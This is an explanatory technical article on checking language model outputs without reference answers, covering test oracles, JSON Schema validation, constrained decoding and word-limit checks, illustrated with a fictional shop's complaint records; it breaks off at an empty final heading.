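# Format, length and idempotence checks on language model outputs when there is no reference answer

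## What can be tested without knowing the right answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers build these models into ordinary software, where the reply often goes straight into another program, such as a database or an order system, so they need a way to tell whether each reply is fit to use. Most real inputs have no reference answer, meaning an output already known to be correct, so developers usually can't check a reply by comparing it with one.

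Code can test some properties of a reply without a reference answer. A few lines can check whether the reply has the required format, for instance whether it parses as JSON, a plain-text notation for records with named fields. Code can also check whether the reply's word count is within a stated limit. A third test is whether an operation is idempotent, meaning that applying it again to its own output changes nothing, or f(f(x)) = f(x). Format and length rules are common in practice, and *PROMPTEVALS* (2025), a dataset of assertions for language model pipelines, has a category for each.

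Judging how much we can infer about correctness from a pass or a failure is harder. It depends mostly on a few ideas from software testing that are older than language models.

### A complaint and its record

Take a fictional shop that uses a language model to turn each customer complaint into a JSON record. The record has four fields: the order date, the product, a flag for whether the customer wants a refund, and a summary of at most 20 words. Nobody has labelled the right records. One complaint reads:

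> I ordered a Brightwell kettle from you on 3 February 2026. It came on 9 February with a crack in the lid. I wrote to you about it the next day and have heard nothing. I want my money back, not a replacement.

The model returns:

```json
{
  "order_date": "2026-02-09",
  "product": "Brightwell kettle",
  "refund_requested": true,
  "summary": "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer received no reply to an earlier message and wants a refund."
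}
```

The record looks fine but contains a date error. The customer ordered the kettle on 3 February, and it arrived on the 9th. Anyone who reads both texts can see the mistake, but the shop bought the model to avoid having to read both.

### The oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is any procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that a good oracle is often missing. Although a program is easy to run on a new input, judging its output can take as much work as doing the task by hand. Some programs are written only because nobody knows the answer, and the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these "non-testable".

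Language models make the problem worse because dozens of different summaries of the kettle complaint would be acceptable, so there is no single string to compare with. The same prompt may also produce different replies from one run to the next. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, note that the hardware and the implementation can cause replies to vary even under settings meant to remove randomness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore says that assertions have to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures. Labels are also scarce. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that a team that prompts a pre-trained model never had to assemble labelled data for training, so it usually has none for testing.

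For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about agents, which are language model systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The teams that chose expensive models said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of expert labour. Of the deployed systems in the survey, 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. That figure is less reliable than the difference between running and labour costs, because the data are from 2025 and the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks.

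If no one tests single outputs, a fault in them can be mistaken for a real result. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) set out to measure how well three language models pick the faithful answer from a pair. Two of the same three models wrote the unfaithful answers in Turkish. A setting capped the judges' replies at five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which was enough for their one-letter verdicts. By mistake, the same setting applied to one of the two writers and cut its Turkish answers to a few words. One judge then scored about 0.64 on Turkish and 0.96 on English. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and again in a controlled experiment. Ballı discovered that the gap was an artefact of the cap only by reading the raw answers.

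Ballı then built a small dataset in a different way, replacing the first number in each of 50 sentences and making the replacement silently fail in 20 of them. Comparing each new sentence with its original caught all 20 failures. The comparison works without any judgement about language because every properly altered sentence must differ from its original.

### Misses and false alarms

Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against a hypothetical one, the ground truth G, that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)).

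A miss is a wrong output that a check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that a check rejects. A sound oracle has no misses, and a complete one has no false alarms. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a check that rejects everything never misses and a check that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Getting both is generally not possible. "Miss" and "false alarm" are plainer and safer terms than "sound" and "complete", which writers use in different ways. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) has "sound test batteries" in its subtitle, apparently meaning tests whose failure certifies a fault. Such tests have no false alarms, so in the 2015 survey's terms they are complete.

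Even a comparison with a reference answer can reject a value that many readers would accept. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (G. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compares extracted values with reference values by exact match, and points out that "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American".

Format, length and idempotence checks are partial oracles because each examines only some of the properties that a correct output must have. Such a check can therefore show that an output is wrong, but not that it is right. The 2015 survey also uses "partial" for an oracle that can judge only some inputs.

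### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A property is necessary for correctness if every correct output has it. Testing for such a property can show that an output is wrong, but it can show that an output is correct only if the property is also sufficient, meaning that only correct outputs have it.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. One possible assertion is that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. If the function reports 2023 as a leap year, the assertion fails, which proves the function is wrong. The assertion passes if the function reports 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400.

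The asymmetry holds for checkers of every kind. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) note in *Metamorphic Testing* that when one of the small verification programs Blum had proposed a few years earlier rejects an output, the output is incorrect, but an output it accepts may still be wrong. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that each step of the returned path follows a real connection, but in a large network it takes too much computation to determine whether a shorter path exists.

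Structured output from language models can also be valid but wrong. Singh and colleagues describe a record that every validator accepts, although it lists a person's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer" and the source supports only "country music artist" and "composer". In their overall results, GPT-5.4's output conformed to the schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values, 99.3 percent of the time and matched the whole reference record 46.9 percent of the time. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) score structural validity and task correctness separately for this reason in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*.

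The stronger inference, from a failed check to a wrong output, holds only if P is necessary for a correct output. A schema for the shop's records might require a date in the order date field. If the next customer writes "my toaster broke, I want a refund" and gives no date, the correct record has an empty field, and the check rejects it. Similarly, a minimum length would have caught Ballı's truncated answers, but it would also have rejected good short answers.

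Guessed properties are especially risky. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* says that the relations testers use in place of expected outputs are often guessed, mined from data or crowd-sourced, so their validity is uncertain. It describes mathematical optimisation as a rare field where theory supplies provable relations. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) read 967 violations of such relations by hand and judged only 62 percent to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was the step that altered the input, which can change the meaning it is supposed to preserve.

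Format and length checks are easier to defend. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking of any oracle what one would point to in defending its verdict, and for these checks one can point to a written instruction. If the shop asked for at most 20 words, a 25-word summary is wrong because it exceeds that limit. The summary may still describe the complaint perfectly, since a length check doesn't test whether the content is true.

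Even when P is a sound choice, the verifier, the code that carries out the check, can have bugs. A verifier that gives February 28 days in every year would reject a correct order date of 29 February 2024. A word counter that splits text at spaces may count a free-standing dash as a word and find 21 words in a 20-word summary. Bugs can also make a verifier accept bad outputs. For example, a format check that looks only for an opening brace will accept a record that breaks off halfway. A rejection proves an output wrong only if P is necessary for correctness and the code tests exactly P.

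### Relations between two runs

All the checks so far, apart from idempotence, use a single run. The 1998 report by Chen and colleagues describes what a tester can learn by running the program again. In an undirected network, the shortest path from x to y must be as long as the one from y to x, so the tester can ask for both and compare their lengths. The tester can also pick a point on the returned path and ask for the shortest paths from x to that point and from that point to y. Those two lengths must add up to the original length. In the report's worked example, a program with one faulty line returns a path of length 34. In a large network, nobody could easily tell whether that length is right, but the reversed query and the two partial queries reveal the fault.

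The report named this method metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve from old ones. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a later review with the same main title, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function over two or more inputs and their outputs. Formally, for n inputs from a set X, with outputs in a set Y, it is a relation R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ. A violation shows that the program is faulty with respect to that property, even if nobody knows which output is wrong.

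A metamorphic relation involves more than one input, so a property of a single output does not qualify. The review's example is −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1, which every correct sine program satisfies but which concerns only one input. Format and length checks are also properties of a single output.

An idempotence check runs the model twice, using the first output as the second input. Some definitions of a metamorphic relation don't allow for this. Terragni gives the common short form, in which a relation between the inputs implies a relation between the outputs. For example, if one number is the negative of another, their squares are equal. A tester can write down both of those numbers before running anything, but the second input in an idempotence check comes from the first run. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues explicitly covers this case by letting a tester construct follow-up inputs from the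 earlier inputs "and, if necessary, their corresponding outputs". Its example divides a path at an intermediate point taken from the first answer. The survey by Zheng and colleagues keeps this broader definition for language models. In its terms, the follow-up input for idempotence is x₂ = f(x₁), and the relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

Sending the same complaint to the model twice is a different test, which shows whether replies vary from run to run. Mughal and Bilal count the equivalent test of the leap-year function as a metamorphic relation, but in the 2018 review the term covers only relations over different inputs.

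Metamorphic relations are necessary conditions, so a program can satisfy them and still be wrong, but several together can detect nearly as many faults as a full oracle. The 2018 review cites an experiment on six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, revealed at least 90 percent of the faults that an oracle could detect. This is encouraging for conventional software, but it would be rash to expect as much from three checks on a language model, since none of them compares the record with the complaint.

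### Three checks on one record

The format check tests whether the kettle record parses, has exactly the four fields, and has a value of the right type in each. The order date must be a real calendar date in year-month-day form, and the refund flag must be a true-or-false value, not the word "true" in quotation marks. The record passes. It also passes the length check, which counts 18 words in the summary.

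To check idempotence, the shop gives the finished record back to the model with the original instruction and compares the second record with the first. This comparison is useful only if the shop intends the operation to leave finished records unchanged.

The order date is still wrong. 9 February 2026 is a valid date, so it passes the format check, and it does not affect the length of the summary. The second run cannot reveal the error because its input is the record without the complaint, and nothing in the record contradicts the date. The record could also have passed all three checks if the model had put 3 February in that field.

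## Checking the format of an output

A format check is usually a sequence of smaller tests. The code finds the record in the model's reply, parses it, validates it against a schema, and then tests whether the fields agree with one another. The order is fixed because each step depends on the one before it. For example, code can't test whether a date is real until it has found the date field. Logging each result separately is useful because a reply that doesn't parse and a reply with an impossible date need different repairs.

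### Finding and parsing the record

Models often wrap a good record in extra text, such as an opening sentence or the three backticks that start and end a markdown code block. A JSON parser that receives the whole reply will reject it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) compared nine model configurations that received their schema only in the prompt, and markdown wrapping was the most common failure. The wrapping often hid a second fault in the record itself, which broke a length or pattern rule. A developer who logs only the first failure would wrongly expect stripping the backticks to fix these records.

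A wrapped record is useless if the shop's database code reads the reply as it stands, but if other code strips the wrapping first, rejecting the reply is a false alarm. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) strips code-block markers before testing whether its baseline models produced valid JSON, so its pass rates aren't comparable with those of a stricter test. Loose extraction can also let errors through. Code that takes the first record in a reply may pick up an example the model wrote before its real answer, so it is safer to reject any reply with more than one record.

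The parser then turns the text into data. It fails on a missing quotation mark, a comma after the last field, or a record that breaks off halfway. Most models now rarely make these errors. Singh and colleagues found that 19 of 21 models had parse failure rates below 2 percent on the text records of the Structured Output Benchmark, although GPT-OSS-20B failed on 13.2 percent. Some parsers also accept records they should reject. If a record contains two order dates, Python's standard parser keeps the last one and gives no warning.

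### Validating the record against a schema

A schema for the complaint record can be short:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["order_date", "product", "refund_requested", "summary"],
  "properties": {
    "order_date": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
    "product": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "refund_requested": {"type": "boolean"},
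    "summary": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}
  }
}
```

This is written in JSON Schema, the usual language for describing the format of JSON data. The schema rules out missing fields, extra fields, an empty summary and values of the wrong type. The order date may be null, JSON's empty value, because some customers give no date. JSON Schema has no rule for counting words, so the 20-word limit needs separate code.

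The date rule is easy to get wrong. Many validators ignore the "format" keyword unless the developer switches on checking for it, so "last Tuesday" can pass as an order date. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) switched it on for their tests in *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark of about 10,000 real-world schemas. Some developers instead use a pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits, but that accepts 31 February.

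A validator can also apply its schema incorrectly. Geng and colleagues call software over-constrained if it rejects JSON that the schema allows, and under-constrained if it accepts JSON that the schema forbids. They wrote these definitions for engines that force a model's output to follow a schema, but the same faults occur in validators. A validator that required the four fields to be in the order listed above would be over-constrained, because the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning.

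A checker can wrongly accept an output when the schema uses "oneOf", a rule that exactly one of several descriptions must fit. *DConstrain* (2026) mentions a real schema that lists integer, string, number, boolean and null under this rule. The value 5 is both an integer and a number, so two descriptions fit and 5 is invalid. Software that checks only whether at least one description fits will accept it.

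Both definitions use the schema as the standard, but the schema itself may be wrong, for example if it requires a date for the toaster complaint. A developer who finds a false alarm therefore needs to check both the schema and the validator. Developers can test the validator with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which contains schemas with examples already marked valid or invalid. A home-made verifier needs similar examples, especially if its results will later be used as a training reward.

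### Relations between fields

The schema above tests each field on its own. A few lines of code can test fields against one another or against facts the shop already has. For example, the order date can't be later than the day the complaint arrived, and the item prices on an invoice must add up to the total before tax and delivery.

| Fault in the reply | Stage that catches it |
|---|---|
| Two different records | Finding the record |
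| Summary breaks off before its closing quotation mark | Parsing |
| Refund flag is "true" in quotation marks | Schema |
| Order date is 31 February | Schema, if date checking is on |
| Order date is a week after the complaint arrived | Relations |
| Order date is 9 February, and the customer wrote 3 February | None |

The format check misses the kettle error because few facts in the record depend on each other. The shop could add a field for the delivery date and require the order date to be earlier. A model that mistook the delivery date for the order date would probably write 9 February in both fields, and the rule would reject the record. But if the shop offers same-day delivery, the rule will also reject correct records of same-day orders.

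### Running the output

A further check for some outputs is to use them and see whether they work. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with configuration files for Amazon's cloud service. Each file lists the servers, databases and permissions that a customer wants the service to create. They gave six models 153 tasks and put each resulting file through a format test, a schema test and a live deployment in an empty account.

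Of the files that were syntactically correct, 42.7 percent failed to deploy. The most common error in the study, at 14.7 percent of the total, was a parameter with no value, which was detected only at deployment. The early stages also raised false alarms. One rule in the format test, which accounted for 2.9 percent of all errors, rejects extra spaces inside brackets even though the file format permits them.

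When a file failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The average share of tasks with a deployable file rose from 24.6 percent on the first attempt to 74.8 percent within 15 attempts. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings the user needed. On average, 25.2 percent of the final files had all of them, which means that many deployable files would not have built what the user needed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better at every stage.

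Some models made up values for the missing parameters. The deployment stage caught the values that didn't exist in the account. The shop's nearest equivalent is to look up the order in its own database, which would expose the kettle error if the customer placed no order on 9 February. This lookup goes beyond a format check because it compares the record with known facts.

### Constrained decoding

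Instead of testing the format afterwards, a developer can prevent the model from breaking it. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding steps in before the choice:

1. An engine reads the output so far and works out where it stands in the schema.
2. It marks the tokens that could come next in a valid record and blocks all the others.
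3. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The engine sets those of the blocked tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The program picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to the first step. The token that ends the reply stays blocked until the record is complete.

If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each allowed token gets the new probability P(t)/Z. Suppose the model has just written the name of the refund field. It gives 0.5 to *true*, 0.2 to *false* and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would begin the invalid string "true". The engine blocks the quotation mark, so Z is 0.7, and the probabilities become about 0.71 for *true* and 0.29 for *false*.

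This guarantees a valid record only if the engine covers the whole schema and the output reaches its end. When Geng and colleagues ran engines on the official test suite in early 2025, the engine XGrammar let through forbidden JSON in 38 of 45 test categories. Another engine, Guidance, did so in one category, but in 25 categories it refused to process at least one schema, a failure the developer can at least see. In 2026, *DConstrain* found more cases where XGrammar accepted complete JSON that violated the original schema.

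An engine can also choose valid tokens forever without finishing, for example by opening one nested object after another. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the output limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, but the share of schema-valid outputs from existing methods stayed well below 100 percent. Commercial services are not fully reliable either. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema for their meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent. Validating the output is therefore useful even when an engine is supposed to guarantee its format. A failure then indicates a problem with the engine, the provider or the length limit.

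### Why a guaranteed pass carries no information

A pass is informative only to the extent that wrong records fail. If every correct record passes, the chance that a passing record is correct is

P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass).

If every correct record passes the format check and half of all records pass, a record that passes is twice as likely to be correct as a record picked at random. When constrained decoding guarantees that every output matches the schema, every record passes, so passing the check doesn't change the chance that a record is correct.

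The constraint may also hide a failure. Suppose the shop's schema required a date in every record. For the toaster complaint, an unconstrained model might write "unknown", which the validator would reject, and an employee could then look at the complaint. A constrained model would have to invent a date. If the schema allows null, the model can leave the field empty, although it may still invent a date.

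### Valid records with wrong values

Strong models nearly always pass a format check, even without any constraint on their output. Singh and colleagues measured this with 21 models and three kinds of source: 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on scanned documents and other PDFs, and 115 based on recordings of meetings. Each record has a question, a schema and a reference answer. Every model received the source as text, so the document and meeting records test how well a model extracts facts from a transcript.

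The benchmark has seven metrics. The JSON pass rate is the share of replies that parse and satisfy the schema. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference, and a reply that fails the schema scores zero on all of them. A perfect response matches the whole reference record. A softer metric gives partial credit for shared words, and the remaining three measure whether the expected fields are present and have the right types. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, had these results:

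| Source | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Perfect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.486 |
| Images | 0.920 | 0.546 | 0.101 |
| Audio | 0.869 | 0.180 | below 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.993 | 0.798 | 0.469 (text and images only) |

Text records make up over 90 percent of the weight in the overall row. On text, passing the format check raises the chance that GPT-5.4's record is fully correct by less than 0.1 percentage points, because almost every record passes. The pass rate also poorly reflects the drop in accuracy on the harder audio task. It fell by 13 points from text to audio, while value accuracy fell by more than 64.

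Part of the gap comes from exact matching, which gives no credit for "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", or for a book number without the prefix "ISBN:". Correct items in a different order also score zero. One sample schema requires a free-text field for the model's reasoning, and two good explanations rarely match word for word. GPT-5.4 scored 0.869 overall on the softer metric, which suggests wording explains some of its errors but far from all. The models also ran without reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so they might do better in normal use.

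The authors may have a commercial interest in the ranking. They work for JigsawStack and give email addresses at interfaze.ai, and a model named Interfaze-Beta ranks sixth on the leaderboard. The gap between format and content doesn't depend on that ranking, since it appears for all 21 models.

Shapiro and colleagues tested the extraction of fields from synthetic invoices and complaints, which is closer to the shop's task. Automatic scoring flagged at least one discrepancy in 642 of the 1,194 extracted records that satisfied the schema. Nobody has yet confirmed by hand how many of these are real errors, and all the records came from one older model, GPT-4o mini.

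### What enforcement did to small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested whether enforcing a schema changes the answers themselves. The main run used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks in each of five output modes, for a total of 15,000 replies. The most useful comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that allows only the answer.

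| Share of replies | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even in a broken record | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid record with the right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 8.7 points if right answers in broken records count, but by only one point if they don't. A team that discards broken records would therefore get about as many right answers with enforcement, but many more wrong ones. With the prompt alone, the share of right answers was 12.0 percent among all records, counting broken ones as wrong, and 19.5 percent among those that passed the format check (12.0 divided by 61.5). With enforcement, both shares were 11.0 percent.

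The published figures imply that one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, improved from about 13 percent to 18.7 percent, because its unconstrained JSON was so often broken. Neither the average nor Ray's measure of the "tax", which counts any gain as zero, shows this improvement. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent. No model in these comparisons had more than 3 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, first with the format described in the prompt and then with the schema enforced. Every entry was valid in both modes, so broken records did not affect the comparison. The model got 91.5 percent of the entries right with the prompt alone, but 48.0 percent with enforcement. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting.

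One request was "Schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo." The constrained model returned the right date, start time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The entry parses, has every field, and meets the schema's requirement that the duration be a whole number of at least 1. Testing relations between the fields doesn't catch the error, because no other field depends on the duration. A calendar program would accept the entry and book a three-hour meeting.

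A stricter schema with a maximum of 120 minutes would reject this entry, but it would also reject a three-hour workshop and still accept 60 minutes for Leo. The number 30 appears only in the request, so a reliable check has to read the request. Even a simple rule that the duration must appear in the request as a number would reject some correct outputs, such as 60 when a customer asks for "an hour".

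The size of the drop is puzzling. Without enforcement, all 200 entries already satisfied the schema, so an engine that blocked only schema violations should have left them nearly unchanged if nothing else differed. The engine may have been stricter than the schema, for instance by forcing a certain field order or spacing. The prompts may also have differed, or the test may have stripped wrapping from the unconstrained replies. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but did find that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs ran it. The experiment is strong evidence that valid entries can be wrong, but weaker evidence that schemas in general make models less accurate.

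### Larger models

Evidence on larger models is mixed, and all the models tested are older than the strongest in use in late 2026. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats on maths, science and logic problems. They tried to give credit for right answers even when the format was broken. All six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss came from requesting the format in the prompt. Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 points from the request alone, and 8.0 when an engine also enforced the format.

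Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But enforcing XML, another notation for structured data, lowered GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The replies were still valid XML. With JSON, the same model's maths accuracy held up.

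*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with enforcement causing most of the loss. Enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy measurement) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Geng and colleagues had found that every engine they tried slightly improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, which may explain part of the difference.

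Under certain assumptions, enforcing a format can't make the correct answer less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding* that the answer's probability under the constraint is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way, each of which is at most 1. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Much of the disagreement arises because the last two assumptions don't always hold. A schema that leaves no room for reasoning changes the reasoning, and Ray gave credit for right answers in broken formats, as did Lee and colleagues.

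Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and format with and without enforcement. Enforcing the format generally maintained or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4 points, came from schemas that contained a fact about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the schema allowed only four-letter answers.

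Enforcing a format helps most when the model would otherwise give good answers in a broken format. On a benchmark of tool calls, in which a model has to name a function and supply its arguments, *XGrammar-2* (2026) raised Llama-3.1-70B's share of correct calls from 45.6 to 86.4 percent and its share of schema-valid calls from 51.9 to 100 percent. If every correct call was also valid, about 88 percent of the valid calls were correct before enforcement and 86 percent afterwards, so most of the broken calls became correct.

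When a problem needs reasoning, it is safer to let the model solve it in free text and then put the answer into the schema in a second call. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and this approach significantly improved results in 42 and worsened them in two. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens.

The shop's task needs little reasoning because the facts are already in the complaint. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three commercial models on their meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The shop can probably enforce its schema without losing much accuracy, but enforcement is unlikely to correct the order date.

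## Checking word limits and other countable instructions

The separate code that checks the shop's 20-word summaries is short because it only counts the words and compares the total with the limit. Deciding what counts as a word is harder, and working out why a summary failed is harder still.

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that made such checks common. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, a set number of bullet points, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, and a ban on commas. Each type has its own checking function, so no prompt needs a reference answer.

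An example prompt in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a page in a UK government collection of model tests, asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program counts the words and highlighted sections and searches for commas. It doesn't compare the summary with the Wikipedia page, so a biography of someone else would also pass if it met those three requirements.

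A prompt counts as passed only if the reply follows every instruction in it. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the individual instructions but passed 76.9 percent of the prompts. These are strict scores, meaning the program tested each reply exactly as GPT-4 wrote it.

Strict scoring fails some replies that followed the instruction. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score to catch such cases. The program makes eight versions of each reply, including the original, by combining three edits in every possible way: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. The reply passes an instruction if any version does, so it can pass despite an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" or a closing line such as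 "Hope it helps." GPT-4 passed 76.9 percent of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3 percent under loose scoring.

Loose scoring also misses violations, especially of word limits. If the limit is 20 words and a summary has two lines of 15 words each, the loose check accepts it because deleting either line leaves 15 words. Zhou and colleagues warn about this, and the scoring script from Google Research (2024) describes the loose result as an upper bound. The script rejects blank versions; otherwise, deleting the only line of a one-line reply would satisfy every upper limit. Strict scoring is better for the shop's summaries because the parser has already separated the summary from any greeting around the record.

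Strong models now pass almost all IFEval prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of them under strict scoring.

### IFBench

A high score on 25 familiar instruction types may not carry over to new ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types. One instruction asks for twice as many statements as questions, and others ask the model to copy part of the prompt into its reply. In the multi-turn tests, the model first answers freely and then has to rewrite its answer to satisfy the instruction.

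GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's instruction types. That is plausible, since developers often generate training examples from those types, but the gap also exists because the team deliberately chose hard instructions for IFBench. A version of the open model Tülu 3 followed 68.6 percent of IFEval's length instructions and 7.0 percent of the instructions in IFBench's "words" category. A model that had never seen IFEval would probably also do worse on IFBench. These results are from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to current models, because stronger ones have appeared since.

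Both benchmarks mostly apply an instruction to the whole reply. The shop's limit applies only to the summary field, so it is what *LIFT* (2026) calls a scoped instruction. *LIFT* presents its benchmark as the only known one that combines scoped instructions, required content and a published training set.

### What counts as a word

A word limit has no definite meaning until someone fixes the counting rule. Take the sentence "The 12-cup coffee-maker wasn't working."

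| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Split at spaces | 5 |
| Split at spaces and hyphens | 7 |
| Count each unbroken run of letters and digits | 8 |
| Divide the number of characters by five | 7.8 |

GNU's *Counting words*, from the documentation of the text editor Emacs, mentions the last rule as a publishers' convention. Commercial software also varies in how it separates words. Claris' *WordCount* describes a function in which a hyphen begins a new word, while GE's *WordCount (function)* describes one with the same name that splits text only at spaces, tabs and line ends.

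IFEval counts the parts of a hyphenated word separately. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), which tests the benchmark's counting code, requires a count of 6 for "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." Splitting at spaces would give 5. None of the word-count tests includes an apostrophe, so they don't settle whether "wasn't" is one word or two. IFEval's count for the coffee-maker sentence must therefore be at least 7, while a checker that splits at spaces returns 5. A summary with 18 words between spaces, three of them hyphenated, would pass a 20-word limit if the checker splits at spaces but fail it under IFEval's rule.

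Sentences are also hard to count. The same file requires the sentence splitter to find two sentences in a passage where counting full stops would give seven, because the passage contains "U.S.A", "Ph.D." and ".com".

Splitting at spaces can't count words in languages that don't put spaces between them. According to the documentation of textmetrics, a text-analysis library, Chinese, Japanese or Korean text without spaces "stays one word". If the model summarised a Chinese complaint in Chinese, a summary of any length could pass the shop's check. A character limit avoids this, but it needs a rule for what counts as one character. The "ï" in "naïve" can be stored as one code or as an "i" followed by a separate accent, so a simple character count can return 5 or 6. The library counts visible characters and gets 5 either way.

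The developer also has to decide which text to count. In a free-text reply, a heading such as "Summary:" adds a word, and so does a free-standing symbol that marks a heading or a bullet point. Putting the summary in its own JSON field removes most of this uncertainty, though a model can still write "Summary:" inside the field.

One remedy is to state the counting rule in the instruction. IFEval does this for paragraphs by telling the model which divider to put between them, so the program only has to count dividers. The shop could similarly tell the model that a hyphenated word counts as one. It could also run two counters and reject a summary outright only if both count more than 20 words. If only one does, the summary is borderline, and a false alarm is more likely than a real violation.

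### Limits, exact counts and tolerances

"At most 20 words" allows 20, but "fewer than 20 words" doesn't. A checker that confuses the two will misjudge only summaries of exactly 20 words, but these may be quite common if the model tends to write up to the limit.

An instruction such as "about 20 words" does not set exact limits, so the developer has to choose a tolerance band, such as 18 to 22 words. That choice can change the results a great deal. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked six models for answers of 8 to 12 words, and 89.4 percent of the answers were in that range. When the same models had to hit an exact count, they succeeded about 47 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the exact targets were 5 words, but most of the gap probably comes from allowing a range.

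Whether to allow a tolerance depends on why the limit exists. If the shop's screen cuts off everything after the twentieth word, accepting a 22-word summary is a miss, but rejecting a 21-word summary is close to a false alarm if a manager only wanted short summaries. For a hard limit, the shop can ask the model for at most 18 words and reject only summaries longer than 20 words, which leaves room for small counting errors without weakening the check.

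### Results at different lengths

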